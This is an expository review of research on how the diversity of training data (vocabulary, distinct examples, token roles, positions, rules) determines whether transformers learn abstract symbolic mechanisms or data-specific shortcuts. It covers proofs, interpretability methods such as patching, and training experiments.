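# Training-data diversity and symbolic reasoning mechanisms in language models

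## What a symbolic mechanism is and what data diversity means

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). On problems that call for reasoning, some networks use a *symbolic mechanism*, which is an internal computation that works on variables or roles and gives the same result whichever tokens fill them. Others reach the same accuracy on their training data with methods that depend on the specific tokens in that data, and these methods go wrong when the tokens change. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science want to know why a network learns one kind of method rather than the other, and much of their evidence concerns the diversity of the training data.

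In one kind of puzzle, "iac ilege iac" is followed by the unfinished group "ptest yi", and the correct next item is "ptest" because the third item in each group repeats the first. The tokens have no useful meaning and the two groups share none of them, so only the pattern carries over. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles of this kind to 13 open-source language models, usually with more than one finished triple before the unfinished one. They note that psychologists had already used the task to argue that people process symbols.

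The pattern is called ABA. It is usually paired with ABB, where the third item repeats the second and the answer to the puzzle would be yi. Both are *abstract rules*, which specify relations between items rather than particular items. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) writes them as C = A and C = B, which makes the relations clearer.

A and B are *variables*, placeholders that any token can fill. The token that fills a variable in a given prompt is the variable's value, and the variable is that token's *role*. So iac has role A in "iac ilege iac" and role B in "ilege iac iac". *Variable binding* links a variable (or an entity) to its value for the length of one input, so the network can retrieve the value later. To answer ptest, a network has to bind A to ptest in the second triple even though A was iac in the first.

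Yang and colleagues require a symbolic mechanism to have two properties, invariance and indirection. Invariance means that the network's internal representation of a variable is the same whatever the variable's value. Indirection means that the variable points to content stored elsewhere in the network.

If half of the vocabulary, including iac and ptest, only ever fills role A in the training data and the other half only ever fills role B, a network can find the rule without comparing anything. It can look at the third token of the finished triple, where a token from the A half means ABA and a token from the B half means ABB. This is a *shortcut*, a solution that fits the training distribution by exploiting a regularity that need not hold elsewhere. The shortcut is as accurate as the real rule on the training data, but if the two halves swap roles, it picks the wrong rule every time, while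 a network that compares the items is unaffected. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on data with varying levels of *role-token bias*, their term for the share of the vocabulary that fills only one role during training.

### The older dispute

The question of whether a network would ever settle on the comparison by itself predates language models. In the 1980s psychologists began to model the mind with networks of simple connected units, a programme called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such models did not adequately explain the *systematicity* of thought, which means that having one thought brings the ability to have related ones. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example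 of someone who understands "dogs chase cats" and therefore also understands "cats chase dogs".

A classical symbol system gets this automatically, because its representations have parts and its operations respond to how those parts are combined. It can infer S2 from any sentence of the form "S1 and S2", whatever S1 and S2 are. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a connectionist network learns by tracking frequencies, so it makes such an inference only because the relevant units were active together in training.

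They also raised the problem of binding. If a network stores "John loves Mary" as the active features John-agent, loves and Mary-patient, then adding "Bill hates Sally" gives a set of six features. The same six would also stand for "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", because the set doesn't record which agent goes with which verb. One could add a separate feature for every combination, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences in the language.

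Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that one could build a symbol system out of network parts, much as one builds a computer out of switches, but they denied that this would give connectionists a rival theory of the mind. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, states the resulting dilemma: a network theory that fails to explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the language of thought. The dilemma looks somewhat different when a network acquires the mechanism through training instead of having it wired in. Yang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against the claim that symbol processing must be innate, but also as support for the claim that abstract reasoning needs some form of symbol processing.

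The psychologist Gary Marcus moved the argument from what networks can represent to what they can learn. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) describes a learner that sees 2 mapped to 2, 4 to 4, 6 to 6 and 8 to 8, and is then given 7. People answer 7, but the rule "return even numbers unchanged and subtract one from odd numbers" fits the four examples equally well and gives 6. The learner's own biases therefore determine which rule it follows. Marcus argued that the popular networks of the time could represent a universal rule such as "the output equals the input" but could not learn to extend it beyond their *training space*, roughly the range of input features that had been active in training.

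A second example shows why. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) describes a training set of binary strings that all end in 0, where the correct output is the same as the input. People given 1111 answer 1111. In a network with one input unit per digit, the unit for the last digit is off throughout training. Back-propagation, the standard training algorithm, changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it, so the connections from this unit keep their random starting values. Training on a million more strings ending in 0 would not change those values, but training on a few ending in 1 would. Marcus used the example to show a limit of a class of networks, but it is also an early illustration of the difference between more data and more varied data.

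Each side of the old dispute has turned out to be partly wrong. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, prove that on a family of tasks with unseen symbols, Marcus's criticism holds for classical fully connected networks but not for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, when they are trained on enough sufficiently diverse data. Griffiths and colleagues conclude from a wider review that large language models now show much of the behaviour that once counted as proof of symbols in the mind. They also caution that a misspelling or a change of capitals can still alter what a model does, and that these models learned from data produced by symbolic systems (language, computer code and mathematics). The models' behaviour may owe as much to the data as to the design.

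### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each position in the input then has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. An MLP can also be a complete network without attention, which is close to the kind Marcus had in mind.

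Each layer computes attention with several *attention heads*. A head computes a query *q_i* from the residual stream at position *i*, and a key *k_j* and a value *v_j* from the residual stream at each position *j* up to and including *i*. The weight on position *j* is proportional to exp(*q_i · k_j*), leaving out a scaling constant, and the weights sum to 1. The head's output at *i* is the weighted sum of the values, so the queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the values determine its content.

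This division lets a head produce a role. In "iac ilege iac", the third token's query matches the first token's key because the two tokens are identical, so most of the attention goes to the first token. If the value there encodes only "first place in the triple" and nothing about iac, the head's output amounts to "same as the first item", which is role A. The head gives the same output for "ptest yi ptest". A head that turns tokens into role representations this way is a *symbol abstraction head*. In pretrained models, Yang and colleagues find such heads at the start of a three-stage circuit that assigns roles, predicts the next role and fetches the token that fills it.

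An *induction head* is a simpler mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. After "iac ilege ... iac", it proposes "ilege". It looks somewhat symbolic because it works for any token, but it can't solve the puzzle, where the current token, "yi", has not occurred before. The puzzle requires continuing a sequence of roles, and an induction head only copies literal sequences.

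The last piece is the *binding ID*, an internal tag that an entity and its attribute share. Li and Webb use the input "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which should continue with "tall". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had earlier found that language models handle such cases with binding IDs. The model adds one vector to the representations of both "Alice" and "friendly", and another to those of both "Bob" and "tall". To answer, it looks up the tag on "Bob" and retrieves the attribute with the same tag. The tags do not depend on which names or adjectives are involved. Binding IDs are more or less the remedy for the John-and-Mary problem. In 1998, Marcus had listed the method of attaching a shared identification code to a variable and its instance among the ways to build variables into a network.

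### How researchers tell a rule from a shortcut

Accuracy on the training data or on new examples of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. Researchers therefore use an *out-of-distribution test*, whose inputs differ from the training data in a controlled way. Studies vary a good deal in what they change. Boix-Adserà and colleagues test on symbols that never occurred in training. Li and Webb keep the tokens familiar but reverse their roles, so that a token that was always A in training now appears as B. A network could pass one of these tests and fail the other. It has had no chance to learn a useful embedding for a brand-new token, and if that token is also the answer, it has had no practice in producing it. A failure on new symbols may therefore come from how the network handles the token, which makes it weak evidence about whether the network learned the rule.

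Passing a test rules out only the shortcuts that the test was built to break, and it doesn't show which mechanism the network uses. Li and Webb trained networks on a vocabulary of 100 tokens, and these networks completed new prompts accurately. But when Li and Webb replaced the internal representation of one rule with that of the other, the answer changed to match on only about 5% of prompts (they call this share the flip rate). These networks therefore did not rely on the kind of role representation that the intervention targets.

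*Patching* is the general name for interventions of this sort. The experimenter replaces an internal activation with the one from another input, to see whether it causes the output. The design of Yang and colleagues is worth following step by step, because so much depends on the choice of the two inputs:

1. Run the model on "iac ilege iac ptest yi". The rule is ABA and the answer is ptest.
2. Run it on "ilege iac iac yi ptest". The rule is ABB and the answer is again ptest.
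3. Return to the first prompt, but replace the activation at the third token with the one recorded there in the second run.
4. See whether the answer moves from ptest to yi.

The third token is iac in both prompts, so the patch cannot bring in a different token. Nor is yi the right answer to either prompt. If the patch makes yi more likely, the effect is hard to explain unless the patch carries the information that this token has role B, which turns the first prompt's rule into ABB.

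The measure of the effect is a difference of differences. Write *f(c)[y]* for the model's raw score (its logit) for token *y* in context *c*, *c₁* for the first prompt, *c₁\** for the same prompt with the patch, *y* for the original answer and *y\** for the answer expected after the patch. Then

*s* = (*f(c₁\*)[y\*]* − *f(c₁\*)[y]*) − (*f(c₁)[y\*]* − *f(c₁)[y]*).

As a hypothetical example, if ptest leads yi by 4 before the patch and yi leads ptest by 2 after it, *s* is 6. A companion experiment keeps the rule fixed and swaps only the tokens in the unfinished triple. It identifies components that carry the literal answer rather than the role.

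Of the methods here, patching gives the best evidence about causes, but it has limits. It can show that an activation is enough to shift the output, but not that the model needs it. To test that, researchers disable components and check whether performance collapses. If a patch has no effect, the model may still use the rule, at positions or in a form that the patch did not touch. Yang and colleagues also analyzed only prompts that the model had answered correctly, which makes sense for studying how the model succeeds but doesn't explain its errors. Finally, a circuit found on one prompt format may not work on another. Griffiths and colleagues mention a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" but breaks under small changes of syntax.

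The third method compares internal representations without intervening. In *representational similarity analysis*, the experimenter records a component's output on many prompts and computes how similar each pair of outputs is. Prompts with the same role at that position should produce similar outputs if the component encodes roles regardless of token, while prompts with the same token should do so if it encodes tokens regardless of role. The experimenter specifies both predicted patterns in advance and checks which one the data match. A related technique trains a simple classifier to identify the rule from the activations for one set of tokens, then tests it on tokens not used in training.

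These comparisons can show that a representation is only partly abstract, which a yes-or-no test of behaviour tends to miss. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of their symbol abstraction heads mostly followed the role pattern but kept some information about the tokens. They leave open whether language models implement symbolic processes exactly or approximate them. However, a network can contain information it doesn't use, so a clear similarity pattern is weak evidence of a mechanism without a patching result to support it.

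### Six things that "diversity" can mean

*Data diversity* is how much the training data vary in a stated respect. The respect matters, because studies that share the word often vary different things. In terms of the puzzle:

| What varies | Little diversity | Much diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 200 different prompts, over and over | 200,000 different prompts |
| Vocabulary | All prompts use the same 50 tokens | Prompts draw on 10,000 tokens |
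| Rules | Only ABA and ABB | Also longer patterns such as ABCBA |
| Relations | Items are either the same or different | One item may also follow another in the alphabet, or be its opposite |
| Positions | The finished triple always opens the prompt | The triple can stand anywhere in a longer text |
| Roles per token | iac only ever fills A | iac fills A in some prompts and B in others |

Rules and relations are easy to confuse. ABA, ABB and ABCBA are three rules, but they all use a single relation, sameness. A network could be trained on hundreds of such patterns without needing to represent "comes after" or "is the opposite of".

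It is also difficult to change one of these without changing another. In Li and Webb's version of the task, a prompt contains four distinct tokens and follows one of two rules, so there are about 11 million possible prompts with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and about 20 quadrillion with a vocabulary of 10,000. Their vocabulary experiment trained every network on 2 million distinct prompts, which is 18% of the possible prompts at 50 tokens and about one in ten billion at 10,000. With a larger vocabulary, the network therefore also sees a much smaller fraction of the possible prompts and sees each token far less often. Any of these three differences might be what discourages a shortcut.

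Counting tokens can also mislead when some tokens are much more frequent than others. Boix-Adserà and colleagues define diversity by how evenly the data spread tokens over the open slots of a rule, so the most frequent token limits how diverse the data can be. If iac appeared in half of all training prompts, the data would have very little diversity by their measure, even with a nominal vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

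## Mathematical proofs that diverse data produce abstract rules

Boix-Adserà and colleagues needed an exact definition of diversity because they were proving a theorem about training. They asked whether *gradient descent*, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its training error, reaches a solution that works for any symbol. This is a separate question from whether any setting of a transformer's weights gives such a solution.

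### A symbol processor built by hand

Proving that a transformer can apply abstract rules is easier than proving that it learns them from data, because building one example is enough. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a symbolic program and compiled it into the weights of a transformer. The network has to learn a pattern from a single worked example in its prompt. If the prompt pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)" and then gives "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the correct continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The network must work out a template from the example (x was V by y becomes V (y, x)) and fill it with phrases of a different length. The case that matters most to them uses prompts made of random,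 meaningless symbols, so knowledge of English can't help.

The program is made of *productions*, rules that carry out an action whenever a condition holds. In the transformer, each variable has its own part of the residual stream, and each value is represented by a vector in that part. Each layer implements one production. Matching queries with keys tests whether a position has the required value for a variable, and the value vectors carry out the action by writing new values. One stage of the program labels the prompt's tokens with structural information, and another uses those labels to direct attention while generating the answer. The program only copies tokens, so the network needs no MLPs.

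Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their programming language is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation a computer can perform. However, they use a modified attention that selects a single position, where standard attention takes a weighted average. They stress that their results concern what transformers can compute, not what they can learn, and they leave to future work whether trained language models do anything similar.

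### Template tasks and a measure of diversity

To study learning, Boix-Adserà and colleagues define a family of problems called *template tasks*. A template is a string of ordinary tokens and *wildcards*, which are variables. A *substitution map* assigns each wildcard a different token that doesn't already appear in the template. For example, if α and β are wildcards, the template ααβST matches QQRST. It doesn't match QQQST, because α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, because β would be S, which is already in the template.

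Every template has a label, which in the main theorem is a number. To produce a training example, one picks a template and a substitution map at random and attaches the template's label, possibly with noise. The puzzle with "iac" and "ptest" becomes a task with two templates, αβα with the label +1 and αββ with the label −1, so the network has to identify which rule a string follows but doesn't have to continue the pattern. Short computer programs also fit this framework. For example, the program "α=1; β=−1; print(α)" has the label +1 whatever the two variables are called. A network *generalizes on unseen symbols* if its output is close to the right label for every string that matches a template, including strings made entirely of tokens that never occurred in training.

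The measure of diversity is a number, *ρ*. For each template and each token, take the probability that the token fills one of the template's wildcards. Then

*ρ* = 1 / (the largest of these probabilities).

If a template has two wildcards and their tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of size *m*, each token fills a wildcard in 2/*m* of the samples, so *ρ* = *m*/2.

The theorem concerns a one-layer transformer trained on *n* samples. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ* (less an amount that vanishes quickly as *n* grows), its error on a string that matches a template is at most

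*C*·√(log(1/*δ*)/*n*) + *C*·√(1/*ρ*).

*C* is a constant that depends on the templates, the noise and the network's settings, but not on *n* or the vocabulary size. The term with *n* accounts for noise in the labels, which averages out over many samples. The term with *ρ* accounts for overlap between samples, and extra data do not reduce it if they use the same tokens in the same proportions. The table shows √(1/*ρ*) for three datasets with two wildcards, and how often two samples share a token.

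| Tokens that fill the wildcards | *ρ* | √(1/*ρ*) | Pairs of samples that share a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, all equally common | 25 | 0.20 | 7.9% |
| 10,000 tokens, all equally common | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 tokens, one of them in half of the samples | 2 | 0.71 | about 25% |

For example, if *δ* = 0.05 and *C* is left out, increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 2 million with 50 tokens lowers the sum of the two square roots from about 0.25 to 0.20. With 10,000 tokens, 1,000 samples are enough to lower it to 0.07. But diversity can't completely replace samples. With ten samples, the sum would be about 0.55 even if no token ever repeated, so a guarantee of very small error requires both *n* and *ρ* to grow.

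These figures compare upper limits on the error, not measured errors, so a large value of √(1/*ρ*) doesn't prove that a network trained on uniform data will fail. The theorem shows that enough diversity guarantees generalization in this setting, but it doesn't show whether diversity is necessary. The size of *C* is also unknown, and if it is large, the guarantee is meaningless for any dataset of realistic size.

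### How the proof works

The proof concerns a very wide transformer in which training changes only the last layer and leaves all other weights at their random starting values. In the limit of infinite width, this network behaves like a *kernel method*. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts the label of a new input from the labels of the training samples, weighted according to these similarities. Here the architecture and the distribution of the random weights determine the kernel.

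Renaming all the tokens consistently in two inputs doesn't change the similarity the kernel assigns them. The similarity between "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest" therefore equals the similarity between any other two ABA triples with no token in common. An ABA triple and an ABB triple with no common token also have a fixed, possibly different, similarity. When the data are diverse, few pairs of samples share a token, so the similarity between any two of the *n* samples depends, with a few exceptions, only on their templates.

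A new ABA triple made of unseen tokens shares no token with any training sample, so its similarities to the training samples are nearly the same as those of a typical ABA triple from the training set. The method's prediction is therefore close to the average label of all the ABA samples, which is the right answer apart from noise. The exceptions are pairs of samples that share a token, because their similarity also depends on which token they share. The expected proportion of such pairs is at most a constant times 1/*ρ*, which is how diversity enters the bound.

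The argument also works only if different templates have different similarity profiles. If ABA triples and ABB triples were equally similar to everything, a kernel method could not tell them apart. Formally, the small matrix of similarities between templates must be invertible. Most of the technical work in the proof is showing that transformers meet this condition for almost any choice of a few numerical settings and for any finite set of templates, as long as no string matches two of them.

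Transformers meet the condition because attention compares the positions of a string with one another. One can write these comparisons as a grid, with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same token and a 0 elsewhere. The rows are 101, 010, 101 for every ABA triple and 100, 011, 011 for every ABB triple, so the grid shows which rule a triple follows but not which tokens it contains.

The theorem proves that the network's behaviour generalizes, but its simplifications keep it from showing that training builds a symbolic mechanism. Ordinary training changes all the weights, whereas the proof holds fixed the weights in which a circuit like the one Yang and colleagues found in pretrained models would have to form. In the theorem's setting, the random attention heads already carry some information about repeated tokens, and the last layer only learns to read it out.

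Boix-Adserà and colleagues found in experiments that training only the last layer can be enough, but the network needed more samples and more passes through the data than one whose weights could all change. They list the reason for this difference as an open question.

With ordinary training, a two-layer transformer did better on unseen symbols as the training set grew. However, the *n* training samples drew their tokens from a vocabulary of *n* tokens, so both numbers rose together. The result therefore agrees with the theorem but doesn't show how much each of its two terms contributed. On the αβα versus αββ task, a learning rate (the size of each training step) that was too high or too low could also spoil generalization, even when the training error was close to zero. More heads in each layer and, in general, smaller embeddings improved generalization.

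### Why fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols

For MLPs, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove the opposite. Each token enters the MLP as a *one-hot vector*, a list of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the token, so every token has its own input unit at every position. Suppose the templates are αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1, and the tokens C and D never occur in training. A network with the right rule would output +1 for CC and −1 for CD.

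CC and CD differ only at the second position, where CC activates the unit for C and CD activates the unit for D. Both units stayed off throughout training, so the data could not make the network treat them differently. Their starting weights were also drawn at random from the same distribution, so swapping the two units before training would not change the distribution of outcomes. The network's average output over the random starting weights is therefore the same for CC and CD.

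Call this average *a*. Whatever *a* is, its squared distance from the correct label is at least 1 for one of the two strings. A network that always answered 0 would have a squared error of 1 on both, so the trained MLP's expected squared error on the worse of the two strings is no lower than that network's. This proves in general the point that Marcus made with binary strings ending in 0. The proof holds for any number of layers, any amount of training data, and the training algorithms in common use.

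A large enough MLP can approximate any reasonable function, so some choice of weights would implement the rule and give the right answers for CC and CD too, but gradient descent doesn't find those weights. This shows why a construction like that of Smolensky and colleagues can't establish what a network will learn.

The kernel argument leads to the same conclusion, because an MLP's kernel only counts the positions at which two strings have the same token. Any two strings with no token in common get the same score, whatever their templates, so all templates have the same similarity profile and the method can't separate them. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that an MLP did better when they gave it the grid of matches between positions as an extra input, which supplies the comparison that attention would otherwise make.

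The theorem assumes that the templates consist only of wildcards, the inputs are one-hot vectors, and there are at least as many unseen tokens as the template has positions. Under these conditions, no amount of diversity helps, because the failure occurs on tokens missing from the training data. The theorem doesn't cover MLPs that receive familiar tokens in new combinations or roles, and some training experiments do find symbolic signatures in MLPs.

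### Copying a symbol that never occurred in training

The positive theorem for transformers covers tasks in which the answer is a number. A language model has to answer with a token, which may not have appeared in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues study the simplest case, the template α with the label α. The training data contain pairs such as A → A and B → B, and the test is D → D. They prove that a transformer consisting of one attention layer makes no progress on the test at the start of training, in the limit of large embedding dimension, even though its training error can fall.

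The input is a single token, so attention has no other tokens to weigh. Only the product of each head's value and output weights, *W_V W_Oᵀ*, matters, because it determines what the head passes on. Training on the pair A → A changes this matrix so that it maps the vector for A to itself. But random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so a change that helps with A has almost no effect on D. The network learns to copy each token separately instead of learning the general operation of copying. More dimensions make the problem worse, and in the experiments transformers failed at copying as their embeddings grew.

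The repair adds one trainable number, *b*, to each head. It replaces *W_V W_Oᵀ* with *W_V W_Oᵀ* + *bI*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. Increasing *b* strengthens copying for all tokens, so what the network learns from A and B carries over to D. A similar number, *a*, improves the comparison between positions by changing the matrix that matches keys with queries from *W_K W_Qᵀ* to *W_K W_Qᵀ* + *aI*. This raises the attention between identical tokens and makes the grid of matches easier for the network to use. On several template tasks, the modified transformers needed roughly a tenth as much data.

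Boix-Adserà and colleagues also tested both changes on ordinary text. They trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from random starting weights on Wikipedia articles, with and without the changes, which add 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. With the changes, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on the Wikitext2 dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on Wikitext103. These gains are modest, though the changes are very small, and they don't show that the model reasons any better.

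In some heads of pretrained GPT-2, the diagonal of the weights stands out, which resembles the effect of adding a multiple of the identity matrix. The pretrained model also learned the αβα versus αββ task better than a copy with random starting weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that the diagonals might be responsible. If so, pretraining on natural text had already produced much of what the repair adds. But the pretrained and random models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagonals.

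The theorem on transformers' failure to copy covers only one-token inputs, a network without an MLP, the very beginning of training, and tokens absent from the training data. A pretrained language model's training data contains almost every token in its vocabulary many times, so a puzzle whose answer is "ptest" doesn't require the model to copy an unseen token.

### Varying positions instead of tokens

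The template theorem concerns diversity in the tokens that fill a rule's open slots. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about the positions of tokens. Each sequence consists of filler tokens, a special *trigger* token, an output token, more filler, and the trigger again. The network has to respond with the output token. During training, the two stretches of filler always have the same length, *ℓ*. If *ℓ* = 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the output token at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9.

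An induction head solves the task by finding the earlier trigger and copying the token after it. A network can also use a positional shortcut. When the two stretches of filler are equal and the second trigger is at position *T*, the output token is always at position (*T* + 1)/2, so the network can copy from that position without finding the earlier trigger. Kawata and colleagues distinguish the two methods by testing on sequences with unequal stretches of filler. With one filler token at the start and five in the middle, the second trigger is at position 9 and the output token is at position 3. An induction head still copies the correct token, but the shortcut copies the filler at position 5.

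In the trigger task, the shortcut is perfectly accurate on the training data no matter how many different lengths the data include, so diversity only makes the shortcut harder to learn. Diversity works differently against role-token bias, because examples in which tokens switch roles are counterexamples to the shortcut.

The reason is that each position has its own one-hot vector, so the network has no single way to represent "halfway back". It has to store a separate link for each sequence length, such as position 9 to position 5 or position 11 to position 6, and only sequences of that length strengthen the link. By contrast, sequences of every length strengthen the link the induction head depends on, which runs from the trigger to whatever follows an earlier trigger.

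Shorter sequences have more influence, because the untrained network spreads its attention evenly and each token in a sequence of *T* receives a share of 1/*T*. Let *q_ℓ* be the proportion of training sequences with filler length *ℓ*. After one step of gradient descent, the positional link for that length has a strength roughly proportional to *q_ℓ*/*ℓ*. The strength of the induction link is roughly proportional to the sum of *q_ℓ*/*ℓ* over all lengths. The *max-sum ratio* compares the strongest positional link with the induction link:

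*R* = max(*q_ℓ*/*ℓ*) / Σ(*q_ℓ*/*ℓ*).

With only one length, *R* is 1. If the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common, *R* = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), which is about 0.48. If the lengths are instead 10, 11, 12 and 13, *R* is about 0.28, close to the minimum of 0.25 for four lengths. Both datasets contain four consecutive lengths, but 1/10 and 1/13 are much closer to each other than 1 and 1/4 are, so no single positional link stands out in the second.

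Kawata and colleagues prove that if *R* is below a threshold on the order of 1 divided by the number of different trigger tokens, the trained network gives the right answer for all combinations of filler lengths that fit within its maximum input. If *R* is above a second threshold of the same order, the network fails on some test sequences. This is a stronger kind of result than the template theorem because it covers failure as well as success.

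The number of triggers matters because each trigger needs its own induction link. With ten equally common triggers, each induction link gets a tenth of the data and is a tenth as strong. The positional links don't depend on the trigger, so they keep their full strength. More variety in the trigger tokens therefore makes the general solution harder to learn, the opposite of what one might expect from the template theorem.

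The two theorems concern different tests, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kawata and colleagues change the positions at test time but keep the training triggers. An induction head that stores one link per trigger would have no link for a new trigger, so it is abstract with respect to position but only partly so with respect to tokens. A shared preference for identical tokens, similar to the parameter *a*, should in principle let all the triggers contribute to a single link.

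Longer sequences lower *R*, but the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the length. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/10. If all lengths from 1 up to some maximum are equally common, the maximum has to reach 12,367 before *R* falls to 0.1. If the lengths start at 10 instead, a maximum of 26 is enough. Shifting the whole range toward longer sequences therefore takes far less compute than keeping the minimum at 1 and raising the maximum.

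Kawata and colleagues also derive the distribution that requires the least computation while keeping *R* at or below 1 divided by the number of triggers. It uses the lengths from 1 up to the number of triggers, with each length's frequency proportional to the length itself. For four triggers, lengths 1 to 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data. All four values of *q_ℓ*/*ℓ* are then equal and *R* is 0.25, compared with 0.48 when the same four lengths are equally common. Counting distinct lengths would not distinguish the two datasets, because they differ only in proportions.

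Their experiments follow the theory fairly closely. They trained the one-layer model on 8,192 sequences for each of many ranges of *ℓ* between 3 and 15. For a given minimum length, accuracy on sequences with unequal filler tended to rise with the maximum length. With more triggers, the network needed a wider range to succeed. Networks trained on narrow ranges made the expected errors. They often gave the token at the halfway point, and some gave the token at the earliest position where an output had occurred in training, where the positional signal is strongest. In one small case, the attention weights showed a strong link from position 9 to position 5 after training on *ℓ* = 3 alone. After training on *ℓ* = 3 to 8, the positional links were weaker and the induction link dominated.

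The proof covers heavily simplified training. The network has one layer, all its weights start at zero, and each of its two weight matrices receives a single large gradient descent step. A one-layer transformer would normally struggle to form an induction head, so Kawata and colleagues write the previous token's identity directly into each position's representation. For finite data, the theorem also requires a number of sequences that grows with about the fifth power of the vocabulary size. The argument depends on each position having its own one-hot vector. Many models encode relative distances instead, and Kawata and colleagues leave open which positional shortcuts can arise in those models.

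To test whether the effect holds under more normal conditions, Kawata and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with MLPs and without the built-in information about previous tokens, updating all the weights together over many steps. They used one trigger token and 32,768 training sequences. Greater variety in *ℓ* again improved accuracy on unequal filler and reduced the positional errors, but the change from one solution to the other was more gradual than in the one-layer model. They stopped training once accuracy on new sequences of the training kind passed 90%, so the experiment shows which solution a network reaches first, but not whether longer training would have changed it.

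## Training experiments that vary vocabulary, examples and token bias

The proofs concern networks much simpler than a working language model. Li and Webb trained complete transformers from random weights and changed one aspect of the data at a time. This makes their study the most direct test so far of whether data diversity determines which mechanism a network learns.

Each input is a complete triple followed by the first two tokens of another, and the model has to predict the sixth token. Under ABA the input is A1 B1 A1 A2 B2 and the answer is A2. Under ABB it is A1 B1 B1 A2 B2 and the answer is B2. The two rules are equally common, and every prompt uses four different tokens picked at random. The layout never changes, so the model only has to choose between the fourth token, which is correct under ABA, and the fifth, which is correct under ABB.

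The models have the dimensions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and about 86 million weights when the vocabulary has 100 tokens.

### The circuit in the trained models

The trained transformers compute the rule at the third token. Li and Webb exchanged activations between prompts that had the same third token but different rules, much as Yang and colleagues had done in pretrained models. The effect at this position came mainly from three attention heads in the first layer. These heads attend from the third token to the earlier token it matches. Their outputs are similar for prompts with the same rule, even when the tokens differ, as expected of symbol abstraction heads.

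The rest of the circuit differs from the one in pretrained models. In the small models, the residual stream at the last position holds A2 and B2 in separate subspaces (groups of directions within the vector). The later layers rotate these subspaces under ABA, so that A2 ends up in the directions the model uses to produce its output, but they don't rotate them under ABB, and B2 ends up in those directions instead.

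Part of the evidence for this rotation comes from simple classifiers. When all prompts follow one rule, the same role is always the right answer, so a classifier trained only on ABA prompts could be detecting either a query token's role or whether it is the right answer. Li and Webb separated the two by testing classifiers on the other rule (ABB in this case), where a different role is the right answer. Classifiers trained on the first five layers always followed the role, and those trained on the eighth layer or later always followed the answer. The switch took place in the two layers between. Plots of the residual stream from layer to layer also trace an arc, as a rotation would. None of this evidence comes from intervening on the rotation itself, so it is weaker than the evidence for the symbol abstraction heads.

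### How the flip rate works

To compare many models, Li and Webb needed one number for how far a model relies on an abstract representation of the rule. Write *z_ℓ* for the residual stream at the third token after layer *ℓ*. They average it over 1,000 ABA prompts to get *e_A,ℓ* and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get *e_B,ℓ*. Both sets use the same tokens, so the two averages differ only because of the rule. On an ABA test prompt, the intervention is

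*z_ℓ* ← *z_ℓ* − *e_A,ℓ* + *e_B,ℓ*, at every layer at once.

On an ABB prompt, *e_A,ℓ* and *e_B,ℓ* change places. Then

flip rate = (test prompts on which the changed model gives the opposite rule's answer) / (all test prompts).

In the prompt "iac ilege iac ptest yi", the rule is ABA and the answer is "ptest". At the second "iac", the experimenter subtracts the average ABA vector and adds the average ABB vector in each layer. The experimenter leaves the tokens the same and makes no direct change at "ptest" or "yi". The prompt counts as a flip if the model then answers "yi", but not if it still answers "ptest" or gives a third token.

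Ordinary patching copies an activation from one other prompt, which may include details specific to that prompt. An average over 1,000 prompts contains very little information about any particular token. A high flip rate therefore means that the model encodes the rule in much the same way for all tokens, and that this encoding controls the answer.

### Results for the four kinds of diversity

Li and Webb generally measured the flip rate when a model's accuracy first reached 95%.

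| What varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200 prompts: near 0% | 100,000 prompts or more: 100% |
| Roles per token | Every token fills one role: near 0% | Any token can fill either role: 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Rules | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

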